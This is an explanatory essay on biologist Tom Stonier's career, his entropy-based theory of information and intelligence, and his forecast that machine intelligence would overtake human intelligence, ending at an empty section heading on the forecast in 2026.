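# Tom Stonier's forecast that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence

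## Who was Tom Stonier, and how did he come to write about intelligent machines?

Tom Stonier (1927–1999) was a biologist who forecast that machine intelligence, his usual term for artificial intelligence, would surpass human intelligence. In *Thinking about thinking machines* (1984), an article for the magazine Creative Computing, he wrote that people had already begun an irreversible process of building machines more intelligent than themselves. In *Beyond Information* (1992), he called the emergence of machine intelligence the most important development in the planet's evolution since life began.

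Stonier was a biologist before he wrote about computers. He fled Germany for New York as a child in 1939, studied biology at Drew University and took his doctorate at Yale in 1955. He started his academic career at Rockefeller University in New York, and from 1962 he taught biology at Manhattan College. He drew on this training when he later wrote about computers, placing them in the history of life alongside the first cells and the first tool-using apes, and asking what they might evolve into.

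### From nuclear war to Bradford

In his first well-known book, *Nuclear Disaster*, Stonier (1964) worked out what would happen if a twenty-megaton hydrogen bomb fell on New York City. Such a bomb has more than a thousand times the yield of the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Gerard Piel, the publisher of Scientific American, wrote the foreword, and the cover promised lay readers an answer "free of political obscurity or popular myth". For the rest of his life, Stonier continued to take a single technology, follow its effects through a whole society, and write up the result for people outside the field.

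The book also helps explain why a biologist from an American faculty joined a British department of peace studies. Accounts differ on how large a part he played there. Geoffrey Goodman's 1999 obituary of Stonier in the Guardian credited him with founding the school of peace studies at the University of Bradford, in the north of England. The university's own history credits Adam Curle, a Quaker and experienced mediator who came from Harvard. According to the University of Bradford's *Archives of the Quaker Peace Studies Trust*, the Quakers and the university each agreed to raise £75,000 for a professorship, and a public appeal launched in March 1972 raised the money within ten weeks. Curle took up the chair in 1973 and began building the department. Stonier joined as a visiting professor, one of the first few academic appointments, and the first 19 students arrived in October 1974.

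Woodhouse (2010), in *Adam Curle*, also names Curle as the founder. Tom Woodhouse was well placed to know, since he was the research assistant in that same first group of staff. So Stonier helped get the department going but did not found it.

Bradford also suited him because its leaders wanted to balance the engineering it had taught as a technical college, which it was until 1966, with new centres that cut across the disciplines. Stonier took the chair of the centre for science and society in 1975, went on to head the school, and was still its chairman at the end of the 1980s. He chose to write about computers, though the post left him free to write about almost any technology that affected public life.

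### Wealth without workers

In *The electronic future*, a talk to information professionals, Stonier (1982) said that people had "slipped into a new society without quite noticing it". He thought they were carrying on in their old ways while an information revolution overtook them. He developed this argument at book length in *The Wealth of Information: A Profile of the Post-Industrial Economy* (1983), which argued that information had become the main source of wealth.

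He gave the reasoning in brief that same year, in a keynote address to the Eighth New Zealand Computer Conference in Wellington. Papers Past's *Social impact of 'information age'*, a digitised report from the newspaper The Press of 27 September 1983, quotes him at length. He argued that when a country spends heavily on education and on research and development, it gains new technologies and workers and managers skilled enough to use them. These create new wealth, and the government uses the resulting revenue to pay for jobs in health care, education and other public services. Because this chain starts with knowledge, Stonier could describe a country's human capital as "the data base of society".

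The same chain explains why he worried about jobs. He told the conference that within two to three decades, between about 2003 and 2013, producing all material goods would need no more than ten per cent of the labour force. He also expected far fewer people to be needed in wholesaling, retailing, banking, insurance and office work of every kind, including in government, and in some middle-class trades such as estate agents and ticket agents.

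This longer list matters more than the ten per cent, because an economy can lose most of its factory jobs without much unemployment if shops, banks and offices take on the people who leave. Stonier expected machines to cut those jobs too, so he called unemployment the number one problem facing Western society. He argued that the private sector's function would be to provide wealth rather than work, and that during the transition only public services could replace the jobs private firms were shedding.

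Stonier's scheme fails if the firms that own the machines keep the gains from automation, because the government then has no money to hire nurses and teachers, however productive the economy becomes. Clive Jenkins, who led a British trade union for scientific, technical and managerial staff, spoke on the same day. He wanted workers to bargain over the gains at the workplace, whereas Stonier relied on the state to spread them afterwards. Under Jenkins's proposal, unions and managers would agree on the choice of new equipment, and workers would take a share of the savings it made.

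The mass unemployment that Stonier feared has not so far reached the United States. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put the unemployment rate for November 2026 at 4.0%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Neither number tests his claim about material production, since people who leave factories can find other work, but both count against his expectation that jobs would vanish faster than private employers could replace them.

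James Robertson shared Stonier's interest in the information economy but questioned his picture of work. *The New Economics of Information* (Robertson, 1989) reports on a seminar at the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, to which Stonier had contributed a paper. In Robertson's summary, Stonier expected a continuing move from machine operatives in manufacturing to "information operatives" in services. This was much milder than his forecast in Wellington that service jobs would disappear too. Robertson thought the more important change might be a move out of employment altogether. Growing numbers of people would do "ownwork", his term for working for themselves or in small co-operatives, often from home, with a mixture of paid and unpaid activities.

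Stonier and Robertson disagreed about whether a job with an employer would remain the normal way to make a living. Stonier assumed that it would, and because he did not expect private firms to offer enough jobs, he looked to the state for the rest. Robertson's alternative would need less public spending, but people would have to find their own tools, premises and income.

Robertson also raised a difficulty for the idea of information as wealth. He pointed out that many people can use the same piece of information, whereas only one can eat a given pork chop. This is much of why information is so productive, but it also means that its producers need legal protection against copying, because a product that anyone can reproduce is hard to sell, and prices often depend on artificial scarcity. A society might therefore grow much richer through information while the people who produce it receive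 little of the money. This is awkward for Stonier's argument but not fatal to it, since he wanted governments to pay for education and research, which is a sensible policy for goods that everyone can use and few can charge for.

### Why education came first

Stonier's main remedy was to double the education budget. Education would supply the skills and discoveries from which the new wealth would come, and create work for teachers and support staff. Stonier said that an attractive enough system would also "keep people off the dole", because people who are studying are not looking for work. This last effect is a different kind of solution from the others, since it lowers the unemployment figures without creating jobs outside education. Jenkins went further, proposing a minimum school-leaving age of 24.

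Stonier wanted to change the content of education as well as its budget. He thought schools should teach children how to live, not just how to make a living, and that education should continue from cradle to grave. When someone in Wellington asked how society would cope with less need for labour, he answered that the Protestant work ethic would have to give way and that the working week should fall by ten per cent every five years. At that rate, a forty-hour week would fall to about 26 hours after two decades and 21 after three.

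Stonier expected computers to do much of the teaching. He predicted that most middle-class homes would have one within seven years, and he wanted the government to provide one for every child because he thought lacking one would be as crippling as being unable to read or write. With a computer at home, he said, children would read by the age of three and know calculus by twelve. In the 1984 article, he wrote that children would learn reading, writing, arithmetic and the beginnings of the sciences and humanities at home, while primary schools would be for play, sport, field trips and handling machinery. Secondary school teachers would become guides to knowledge and treat pupils as junior colleagues, and pupils would spend most of their time on projects they chose themselves.

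These were bold claims, since Stonier himself expected most good educational software to appear only later in the 1980s. He also stood to gain commercially from the policy he was urging on governments. At the time of the Wellington speech he was president of Applied Systems Knowledge, which The Press described as the largest educational software house in the United Kingdom, and in 1985 he co-founded Valiant Technology, a London company that made small robots for teaching children to program. He had campaigned for computers in the classroom since the 1970s, so there is no reason to think that the business came before the conviction, but his commercial interest is a reason for caution about his claim of calculus at twelve.

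### From the economy to the theory of intelligence

Stonier's 1984 article shows most clearly how he moved from writing about jobs and schools to writing about superhuman machines. In it he compared the computer with a series of earlier upheavals, each older and deeper than the last. He ranked it with the Industrial Revolution because it was changing how people worked. He also ranked it with the invention of farming, which had made wandering hunters settle down, because the computer was entering the home and would change where people worked and how their children learned.

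Stonier supposed that children who grew up with computers would think so much more clearly than other people that they would almost be a new subspecies, for which he suggested the name *Homo sapiens cerebrus*, "or some such". He compared them with the early human ancestors who first took up weapons. Although the name sounds like a joke, he was apparently serious in predicting that they would come to dominate everyone who did without the new technology. That prediction makes his demand for a computer for every child look more like a precaution than a teacher's enthusiasm.

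The last comparison was with the origin of life, and by then his subject had changed from people who use computers to the computers themselves. The forecast grew out of his work on the economy, in which he had asked what happens when machines take over one mental task after another. He pursued that question further than an economist would have.

Stonier's writing on machine intelligence also took up concerns from his earlier book *Nuclear Disaster*. In *Beyond Information*, he discussed the spread of machine intelligence into defence and military planning, and saw some hope that computers holding expert knowledge could support human judgement and help prevent disasters with advanced technology.

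To support a forecast on this scale, Stonier needed a theory of intelligence that covered both people and machines. He planned it as a trilogy but changed the plan as he wrote. According to the publisher's description of the first volume, *Information and the Internal Structure of the Universe* (1990), the second book would present a general theory of information and the third would cover the evolution of human and machine intelligence. Instead, he covered intelligence in the second book and meaning and the brain in the third.

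Stonier told an online discussion group of information scientists in December 1997 that this third book had taken him well over five years of part-time work. Pedro Marijuán, a member of the group, had called the book a rather premature synthesis and complained that it relied too heavily on analogy. Stonier conceded that he had suffered from "information overload", had left out many relevant references, and was ignorant of large areas of established knowledge. But he defended analogy as a powerful tool for thinking as well as for teaching, and he quoted the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's view that somebody has to attempt the grand synthesis, even at the risk of looking foolish. He was keeping his more utopian ideas about technology for another book, *From Ape to Essence*, if he could find a publisher.

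The three volumes that he did complete are these:

- *Information and the Internal Structure of the Universe* (1990) makes the case that information is as much a part of the physical universe as matter and energy.
- *Beyond Information: The Natural History of Intelligence* (1992) follows the evolution of intelligence up to machines, and contains the forecast.
- *Information and Meaning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (1997) offers a theory of how the brain comes to understand the information it receives.

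## What did Stonier mean by information and intelligence?

In *Towards a new theory of information*, Stonier (1991) began by assuming that information is a basic property of the universe, which was the thesis of his 1990 book, and that any organised system contains information. A snowflake therefore contains information whether or not anybody looks at it. Stonier wrote in *Information Physics* (1990) that information "does not have to have meaning to exist".

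Stonier's best argument that information can exist outside minds came from biology. DNA carried the instructions for building organisms for billions of years before any organism had a brain, as Janus (2017) explains in *Objektivistički pristup informaciji Toma Stoniera*, a Croatian thesis on his theory. The argument is sound, but it proves less than Stonier wanted. A cell has machinery that reads DNA and builds proteins from it, so the example shows only that a reader need not have a mind. It leaves open whether a pattern that nothing reads, such as a snowflake's, contains information. Robinson and Bawden report in *Mind the gap* (2011) that the information scientist Birger Hjørland regards patterns as nothing more than patterns until they inform somebody about something.

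Stonier modelled his definition of information on the definition of energy in physics. Physicists define energy as the capacity to do work, and he defined information as the capacity to organise a system or keep it organised. Robinson and Bawden contrast this with the information scientist Marcia Bates's view that information is the order already in the system. Bates's definition looks easier to measure, and what Stonier went on to measure was much closer to her definition than to his own.

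### From entropy to information

To put a number on organisation, Stonier turned to entropy, which grows with the number of microscopic arrangements a system could be in. Bawden and Robinson (2014), in *A few exciting words*, explain the idea with a small bottle of blue ink poured into a large tank of water. The ink spreads until the whole tank is pale blue, and nobody sees it gather again in one corner. No law forbids the molecules to gather. There are just vastly more ways to arrange them throughout the tank than in one corner, so random motion almost always leads to an even spread. In modern notation, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's measure of entropy is

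S = k log W

where S is the entropy, W is the number of possible arrangements, log is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin.

In *What Is Life?* (1944), Erwin Schrödinger wrote the same formula with D, for disorder, in place of W. He suggested that entropy with a minus sign was a measure of order, and that living things stay orderly by feeding on it. Stonier (1990), in *Information and Entropy*, reasoned from there that the more disordered a system is, the less information it contains. He treated this as a simple inverse relation and replaced D with I0/I:

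S = k log(I0/I), or equivalently I = I0·e^(−S/k)

Here I is the information the system contains, and I0 is the information it would contain at zero entropy, the state of a perfect crystal at absolute zero. I halves each time the entropy rises by k log 2, about 10^−23 joules per kelvin.

Even if information does fall as disorder rises, many formulas have that property, and Stonier gave no reason in the argument above for preferring his. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had proposed a different one in 1948, in which information is the negative of entropy. Equal rises in entropy remove equal amounts of information in Wiener's formula, but equal fractions of the remaining information in Stonier's.

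### Melting ice

Stonier converted entropy into bits at about 10^23 bits for each joule per kelvin. A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so each halving of I counts as a loss of one bit.

Melting one mole of ice, about 18 grams, takes roughly 6,000 joules of heat at 273 kelvin. Dividing the heat by the temperature gives a rise in entropy of about 22 joules per kelvin. At Stonier's rate, the ice loses some 2 × 10^24 bits as it melts, or just under 4 bits for each of its 6 × 10^23 molecules. That figure is sensible, because a molecule in ice has a fixed place among fixed neighbours, and melting has the same effect on the entropy as giving each molecule about 14 times as many arrangements.

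The exchange rate is standard physics. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard had already found that a measurement with two possible outcomes must produce k log 2 of entropy, and Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett later connected the same quantity with erasing a bit in a computer. But Stonier presented the rate as a conversion between information and energy, which is not quite right, because a joule per kelvin is a unit of entropy. The number of bits that correspond to one joule depends on the temperature. It is about 4 × 10^20 at the melting point of ice, and half as many at twice that temperature. Einstein's equation, by contrast, gives the same energy for a gram of matter at any temperature.

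Another problem is that the bits measure the logarithm of I0/I, not I itself. When the ice melts, it loses 2 × 10^24 bits, but I shrinks by a factor of 2 raised to that power. Written as a decimal, the fraction that remains would begin with more than 10^23 zeros. If I were an amount of information in the ordinary sense, melting would destroy practically all of it, leaving almost none to be lost when the water boiled. Two identical blocks of ice also lose twice as many bits as one, just as they have twice the mass, whereas the factor by which I shrinks is squared. Stonier wanted to place information alongside matter and energy, and the bits suit that purpose much better than the I in his equation.

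In the 1990 book, Stonier applied his method to crystals and to trypsin, a digestive enzyme that stops working when heat unfolds it. He later described the method as a way of calculating lost organisation "in terms of bits lost". That wording connects the two quantities, but only for changes. Comparing a system before and after a change cancels out the unknown I0, so the difference in bits is well defined. The equation does not supply a value for I0, so it leaves the total undefined and cannot show whether a bacterium contains more information than a crystal. A history of life as growing information needs such comparisons, though the forecast about machines may not.

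### More order, or more surprise?

Stonier regarded his view as the direct opposite of the one most engineers use. Claude Shannon, who worked out the mathematics of communication at Bell Laboratories in the 1940s, measured the information in a message by how many other messages the sender might have sent. Robinson and Bawden illustrate this with a set of index cards. If the cards are in alphabetical order, a few words describe the whole arrangement, so in Shannon's sense they contain little information. Shuffled cards contain much more, because describing their order takes a long list. By the same reasoning, ice gains nearly 4 bits per molecule when it melts, whereas Stonier held that it loses them.

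Shannon and Wiener gave information opposite signs, but neither disputed the other's numbers, and Shannon himself called the difference a "mathematical pun". As Bawden and Robinson explain, Shannon counted how much somebody would learn by finding out the exact arrangement, while Wiener treated the same uncertainty as missing knowledge. Stonier in effect sided with Wiener, though he credited Schrödinger with the idea and did not cite Wiener.

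Bawden and Robinson think that information is neither entropy nor its opposite, because entropy is a poor guide to order, so changing the sign in Stonier's equation would not resolve their objection. They imagine the ink in the tank drawing together into an exact likeness of the Statue of Liberty and then shrinking into a small featureless blob. The blob takes up the least space and so has the fewest possible arrangements, which means that, by Stonier's equation, it contains more information than the statue.

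Their example of the whole universe is an even harder case for Stonier. The universe began as a smooth hot gas, now contains galaxies, planets and people, and will probably end as a cold uniform emptiness. Its entropy rises throughout, so I falls throughout, even while everything Stonier called organisation was appearing. He could correctly answer that stars and organisms are local exceptions, which keep or build their order while entropy rises around them, as Schrödinger had argued for living things. But then the growth of organisation needs a different measure from the one he gave.

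Stonier counted libraries as stores of information, and shuffling all the books would ruin one. Yet moving books around does not change their thermodynamic entropy, and shuffling them heats the room no less than sorting them does. Stonier's equation therefore does not capture the loss at all. Bawden and Robinson suggest looking instead at measures of complexity, which give high values to things that combine pattern with irregularity. A crystal, which repeats one unit, would score low, and so would a gas. Such measures would suit Stonier's purposes better than entropy does.

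### Pencils, steam engines and infons

Stonier also divided information into two kinds, according to the state in which work leaves a system. He said that work becomes structural information when it leaves the system in a stable state. Janus gives Stonier's example of somebody putting a pencil on a table, where it stays. If the work leaves the system in an unstable state, Stonier called the result kinetic information. A machine needs structural information to produce kinetic information, so he expected a high-pressure steam engine to contain more structural information than a low-pressure one.

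The pencil is a bad example for Stonier's theory. Lifting a pencil onto a table gives it potential energy but need not change its entropy, so by his equation its information need not change either. His two accounts of information therefore conflict in this case.

The steam engine is a better example, because an engine's design affects how much work it gets from its fuel. Stonier made the same point about plants. A leaf splits water at about 25°C, whereas a simple physical system needs more than 1,000°C, and he attributed the difference to the leaf's organisation. The leaf still needs energy from sunlight to split water, but its structure directs that energy to the right place, and "the capacity to organise a system" is a fair description of that.

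His boldest proposal was the infon, a particle of information with neither mass nor momentum. He put it in an appendix of speculations. As candidates he suggested phonons, which are units of vibration in a solid, excitons, which are packets of energy that travel through a crystal, and the holes that electrons leave behind when something knocks them out of an atom. All of these are familiar to physicists, who already describe them in terms of atoms and electrons and have no need of a further particle. (The mathematician Keith Devlin used the same word in 1991 for an item of meaning, which is a different idea.)

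In a letter of May 1999, published online as *Definition of information*, Stonier explained that he had speculated about infons to draw attention to the physical reality of information. The infon was therefore closer to a teaching device than to a prediction, and his theory loses little without it. When a reader asked about the apparently contradictory definitions of information in his trilogy, Stonier replied that it was a mistake to insist on a single one, because DNA, computers and human speech store and transmit information in quite different ways. He thought the science of information was about as far along as the physics of energy had been at the end of the eighteenth century. In the same letter he called entropy a "ridiculous concept" that scientists could replace with lost organisation, although he had no way of measuring organisation except through entropy.

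The comparison with energy is a fair argument for patience. But physicists came to accept that heat and motion were forms of one thing because they could measure both and found that a given amount of one always yielded the same amount of the other. Stonier had no such measurement connecting the information in a steam engine with the information in a sentence.

Physicists and philosophers still argue over his first assumption. AIP's *A proposed experimental test for the mass-energy-information equivalence principle* (2022) describes a way to test a conjecture that goes further than he did. The conjecture is that stored information has mass, so a full hard drive would weigh very slightly more than an empty one. Jaffe (2025), in *Energy and Information*, argues that information is not energy but a description of how matter and energy are arranged, encoded on something physical. The philosopher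 of science John D. Norton, in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, thinks that information contributes nothing to thermodynamics. The ice example illustrates Norton's point, since the figure of 22 joules per kelvin came from heat and temperature, and converting it into bits added no new fact about the ice.

### A range of intelligence

In *Beyond Information*, Stonier defined intelligence as a system's ability to analyse its environment and respond in ways that make it more likely to survive or reproduce. This definition does not require a brain or consciousness, so he could apply it to a very wide range of systems.

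Stonier ranked crystals lowest. A growing crystal takes up molecules that fit its pattern and mostly leaves out those that do not. Janus notes Stonier's interest in clay crystals, whose patterns might store and pass on information much as an abacus does. Stonier called this proto-intelligence because a crystal processes information but never learns, and he thought true intelligence began with learning. A simple thermostat would also belong in this category, since its response to a room's temperature does not change with experience.

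DNA comes next, which Stonier regarded as a kind of memory, and then insect colonies. An ant or a bee can do little alone, but a colony whose members communicate can run a nest or stock a hive with honey. This is collective intelligence, the ability of linked units to solve problems that no single unit can. Stonier thought that human societies had it too. *Information Technology, Collective Intelligence and the Evolution of Human Societies* (Stonier, 1992) compares two discoveries in physics. Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen discovered X-rays alone in the 1890s and was the only author of the announcement. The 1980s report that gave clear evidence for the W boson, a subatomic particle, had 135 authors from fourteen institutions, and thousands of other people had helped with the engineering, administration and funding.

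The discovery of the W boson is a good example of collective intelligence, since no individual could have designed, built and run the experiment. The contrast with Röntgen is less convincing. He worked with glass tubes that other physicists had developed, and he could interpret the glow he saw because he had learned physics from other people. If that counts as being linked, his discovery was collective too, and the experiments of the 1980s differed mainly in the size of their equipment and their cost. Collective intelligence in humans would then be much older than Stonier's example suggests, which is consistent with his theory.

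Some biologists now attribute cognition to a similarly wide range of systems. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) include single cells and collectives of very mixed composition. They also propose measuring cognition by how efficiently a living system searches through a huge number of possible actions. Stonier had no comparable measure, so he could say that an ant colony and a person were both intelligent, but not how much their intelligence differed.

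### Chess programs and evolving species

Capurro and Hjørland (2003), in *The Concept of Information*, point out that definitions are more or less fruitful, rather than true or false. A strange result therefore does not refute Stonier's definition of intelligence, but it may show that the definition is poorly suited to his purpose of putting machines and living things on one scale.

A chess program analyses a position and chooses a good reply, and modern ones can learn the game by playing against themselves. But a program that loses does not die or leave fewer offspring. Read literally, Stonier's definition therefore excludes it, although chess was for decades the standard test of machine intelligence.

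One could defend Stonier's definition by saying that people copy and improve the programs that win, so good play does help a program to "reproduce", much as a high yield helps a variety of wheat. But whether a program counts as intelligent would then depend on its users. If a company deleted its best program and kept selling a worse one, the worse one would have the better claim to intelligence, even though neither program's play had changed.

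Intelligence seems better defined by goals than by survival. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, defines it as the ability to achieve goals, in a framework meant to cover physics, biology, humans and AI. A chess program then qualifies, because it has the goal of winning. But Stonier wanted to present machines as evolution's next step, and with this definition he would have lost the link to evolution that survival and reproduction provided. Under the goal-based definition, a machine can be highly intelligent without having any stake in its own future.

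An evolving species raises the opposite difficulty, because its survival is at stake but it is hard to find anything that learns. Stonier still counted evolution as learning. When a doctor treats an infection with an antibiotic, most of the bacteria die, but a few may have a mutation that protects them. Their descendants inherit it, and the next course of the same drug fails. The population now responds better to its environment and keeps the improvement in its DNA, which is much like learning. But no bacterium worked anything out, so the half of the definition about analysing the environment applies only loosely. Natural selection also does not reliably help a species to survive. It can favour a trait that lets some members crowd out the rest even if the trait makes the species more likely to die out.

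Counting evolution as learning also blurs the line between proto-intelligence and intelligence. A bacterium that never changes its behaviour falls below the line, even though the population it belongs to is above it. Likewise, a chess program that keeps repeating its mistakes may belong to a series that steadily improves, because its programmers correct the mistakes in the next version. The learner is then the programmers and their programs together. Stonier would probably have accepted this, since he did not think of machine intelligence as separate from people. In the preamble to *Beyond Information*, he described it as emerging inside human society, as the first self-copying molecules had emerged in a soup of simpler ones.

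## Why did he think machines would overtake people, and when?

Stonier published the forecast in at least four versions between 1984 and 1992. His conclusion hardly changed, but his dates did.

In the 1984 article, Stonier admitted that machine intelligence was still primitive, but he thought it "the height of blindness" to doubt that machines would one day handle information far better than people. He allowed "decades, centuries, or if need be, millenia" for this. He expected people to find it painful to give up the belief that they understand things better than anyone or anything else, as they had found it painful to learn that the earth is not the centre of the universe and that humans descend from other animals. He saw no reason to hurry towards machines that surpass people, but he did not think anyone should try to stop short of them.

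Four years later, in *Machine intelligence and the long-term future of the human species* (AI & Society, 1988), he argued that machine intelligence could evolve without any theoretical limit, whereas the human brain could not. He thought machine intelligence would very probably overtake human intelligence within the lifetime of his readers' children. A child born in 1988 has a fair chance of living into the 2070s, so he had cut the range from millennia to about a century.

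Stonier gave his most exact dates in a 1991 paper. He predicted that chess computers would beat the world champion during the 1990s and that machines would start to surpass individual humans during the 21st century. The word "individual" narrows the claim considerably because, given his view of collective intelligence, a machine might outdo any one physicist and still be no match for the large team that found the W boson.

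In the preamble to *Beyond Information* (1992), Stonier gave no date, though he wrote that machine intelligence had already set irreversible processes in motion. In the chapter on the future, a section called "Why Computers will Become Smarter than People" comes directly before one called "Why Human Intelligence will Remain Ahead of Machine Intelligence for Some Time". The two titles are consistent with each other and with the 1991 dates, since machines could still overtake people after a period of being behind.

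His other writings suggest two reasons why the human lead might last. He expected children who grew up with computers to think much more clearly than their parents, which would raise the level of intelligence that machines had to surpass. He also believed that engineers would need knowledge of the mind that scientists did not yet have.

### The argument and its premises

Put together from these versions, Stonier's case rests on four premises:

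1. Machines already do some single mental tasks far better than people.
2. Engineers will in time be able to extend computers to every other mental faculty.
3. People pour their collective knowledge into machines.
4. Computers help to design their successors, as steam engines never did.

The claim about single tasks was clearly true in 1984, when a pocket calculator already did arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person. But it is little reason to expect machines to surpass human intelligence as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes search engines, voice assistants and chess programs as narrow AI, meaning systems that perform well in one domain and cannot apply their abilities elsewhere. Engineers could keep adding such systems forever without building anything that a reasonable person would call more intelligent than a human. Stonier conceded that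 many of the computer's feats reflected "only some single capacity".

The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise about every mental faculty, which Stonier meant broadly. He expected computers to deal with complex issues of the economy, human relations, the intellect and people's emotional make-up as they already handled mathematics, at a level far beyond human ability. If that happens, machines will be more intelligent than people by almost any definition. The premise is almost the same as the conclusion, so it needs better support than the others.

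Stonier supported his forecast by arguing that scientists were learning more and more about how the mind handles information, and that engineers could build what scientists understood. This is a reason to expect progress, but not to expect it soon. Lombardo (2023), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, recounts what happened after the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s. Early programs could prove theorems and calculate easily, but reasoning, perception and common sense turned out to be much harder, so researchers could not reliably judge from success with one ability how long the next would take.

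Stonier was also too optimistic about neuroscience. In his message to the online discussion group in December 1997, he wrote that before another decade had passed, "we will have a very good understanding of how the brain works". Neuroscientists still have no agreed account of how the brain produces thought.

This failed prediction weakened the forecast less than one might expect, because engineers built capable machines without first understanding the brain. The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from huge amounts of text and other data. Their designers took little from the brain beyond the rough idea of a network of simple connected units, which learns as the strengths of its connections change. Stonier came closer to this method in *Beyond Information* (1992) than he had in 1984. His discussion of the future of machine intelligence in that book emphasized neural network computers, which work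 on this principle.

In 1984 he had compared people who could not imagine self-replicating thinking machines to someone in 1910 looking at an aeroplane and saying it would never reach the moon. People did reach the moon, but by rocket, because an aeroplane's wings and propellers need air. Similarly, Stonier had good reason to think that machines would acquire more of the mind's abilities, but he was wrong about how engineers would achieve this.

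He compared machines with individual humans because one machine can hold what thousands of people have learned, while each person must learn almost everything afresh. In his day the best examples were expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. In an essay published by Edge, the roboticist Hans Moravec credited them with matching human experience in narrow fields. Language models have since made the premise about collective knowledge much stronger, because they are trained on text from many millions of writers.

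Still, a library also contains more knowledge than any of its readers, and nobody thinks it is more intelligent. Collective knowledge gives a machine an advantage only if the machine can find the relevant part and reason with it. Moravec made a similar complaint about the computers of the late 1990s, which he called "shallow bowls" despite their isolated successes. The premise strengthens Stonier's case if machines gain the other mental faculties, but it does not show that they will.

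### Machines that design machines

Stonier remarked that no steam engine ever designed another steam engine. This is true, although steam engines did help to make other steam engines by driving the lathes and hammers in workshops. Computers were new in that they helped to design other computers. Engineers in 1984 already relied on them to lay out circuits that were too complicated to draw by hand.

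He went on to ask whether computers would one day surpass humans and then no longer need them "in order to achieve replication". This question combines the ability to improve a design with the ability to replicate it. A factory that builds exact copies of itself replicates without improving anything, whereas a program that designs a better chip improves computers but may need thousands of people to manufacture the chip. Machines would have to improve their designs to become more intelligent than people, and they would need to replicate only to do without people afterwards.

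Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* describes the common belief that once machines take over the design of smarter machines, slow humans will no longer hold back their development. I. J. Good had called the result an intelligence explosion. Stonier accepted much the same premise in 1984 but still allowed millennia for machines to overtake people. He seems to have valued the premise as evidence that computers belonged in the history of evolution, where things that reproduce gradually change.

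None of the four premises depends on his physics of information. Three are claims about what computers can do and how people use them. The premise about every mental faculty does assume that thinking is information processing, which a silicon machine could do as well as a brain. But someone could accept that and still deny that a snowflake contains any information. The publication dates also support this reading, since the forecast appeared in 1984 and his book on information as a physical property in 1990.

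Stonier drew on physics to argue that his forecast was inevitable. In *Beyond Information*, he treated intelligence as the inevitable product of an advanced information system, so machines overtaking people would be one more step in a process as old as the universe. His equation cannot support this argument because it doesn't give the total information in a system, and the forecast is more convincing as a claim about engineering.

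### How fast computers were improving

Goodman (1999), in the Guardian obituary *Tom Stonier*, quotes Stonier as saying that computer power had grown roughly tenfold every six or seven years for 30 years or more. At that rate, he said, it would be about 1,000 times greater early in the twenty-first century.

Tenfold growth every six to seven years means doubling about every 1.8 to 2.1 years. This is almost exactly the rate in Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel. Lombardo states the law as computers doubling in circuits and processing speed for a given area about every two years, at the same cost. A thousandfold increase takes three tenfold steps, or 18 to 21 years. Goodman does not date the quotation, but if "early in the next century" means about 2005, Stonier was speaking in the mid-1980s.

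The extrapolation was good. Intel's 386 processor of 1985 had 275,000 transistors, and its Pentium D of 2005 had about 230 million, roughly 840 times as many.

Using a growth rate to predict when machines will overtake people also requires an estimate of how much computing power human intelligence needs, and Stonier did not give one. Lombardo reports Moravec's estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 100 million million instructions per second, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 20,000 million million calculations per second. If an instruction and a calculation are roughly equivalent, Kurzweil's figure is 200 times higher. At Stonier's rate of growth, computers would become 200 times more powerful in only 14 to 16 years. Even very large disagreements about the brain's computing power therefore make little difference to the date, provided that computing power is all that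 matters.

Hardware was necessary, but people also had to find the right methods and assemble the data. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's figure in 2013, when no program could hold a sensible conversation on an ordinary range of subjects. Stonier's growth figures support his view that machines would keep improving, but they are little help in predicting when machines would become more intelligent than people.

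### The chess prediction

The only part of the forecast with a narrow date came true. On 11 May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the last game of a six-game match. Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. According to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), Kasparov had never lost a match before.

Stonier deserves some credit for this prediction. When he made it in 1991, Kasparov had beaten IBM's earlier machine, Deep Thought, in both games of a 1989 match, and forecasts about chess had a poor record. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. But chess programs had been improving steadily for decades, mostly because faster computers could examine more positions, so anyone who trusted Stonier's growth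 figures could have reached the same conclusion.

He did not think a chess win would show much, and called chess a superficial test. His 1984 article supplies a reason, since a chess machine is a clear example of a computer with only one capacity. Many people said the same after Deep Blue's match. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* reports, with some irony, the consoling view that Deep Blue was an idiot savant and that the match was no more interesting than a contest between a pole-vaulter and a helicopter.

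Specialists disagreed about how far the comparison held. *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, a contribution to an online discussion group, sets out the views of Simon and the philosopher John Searle. Searle thought chess mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and each position has a best move. That is right in principle, but neither a person nor a machine can find the best move by checking every possible game, since Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 of them. Simon admitted that he had not foreseen how much Deep Blue would depend on brute force. But he thought that it also searched selectively, and that it differed from a human player mainly in how much it used each method.

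Simon's answer makes Deep Blue's victory a little more significant than Stonier's word "superficial" suggests. The machine had reached the top of a demanding intellectual activity by a largely non-human method, which showed that engineers can surpass a human ability without copying it. But Stonier was right on the larger question. Deep Blue could only play chess, and Moravec estimated, as Lombardo reports, that it had about 3% of the brain's processing power.

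### The forecast in 2026

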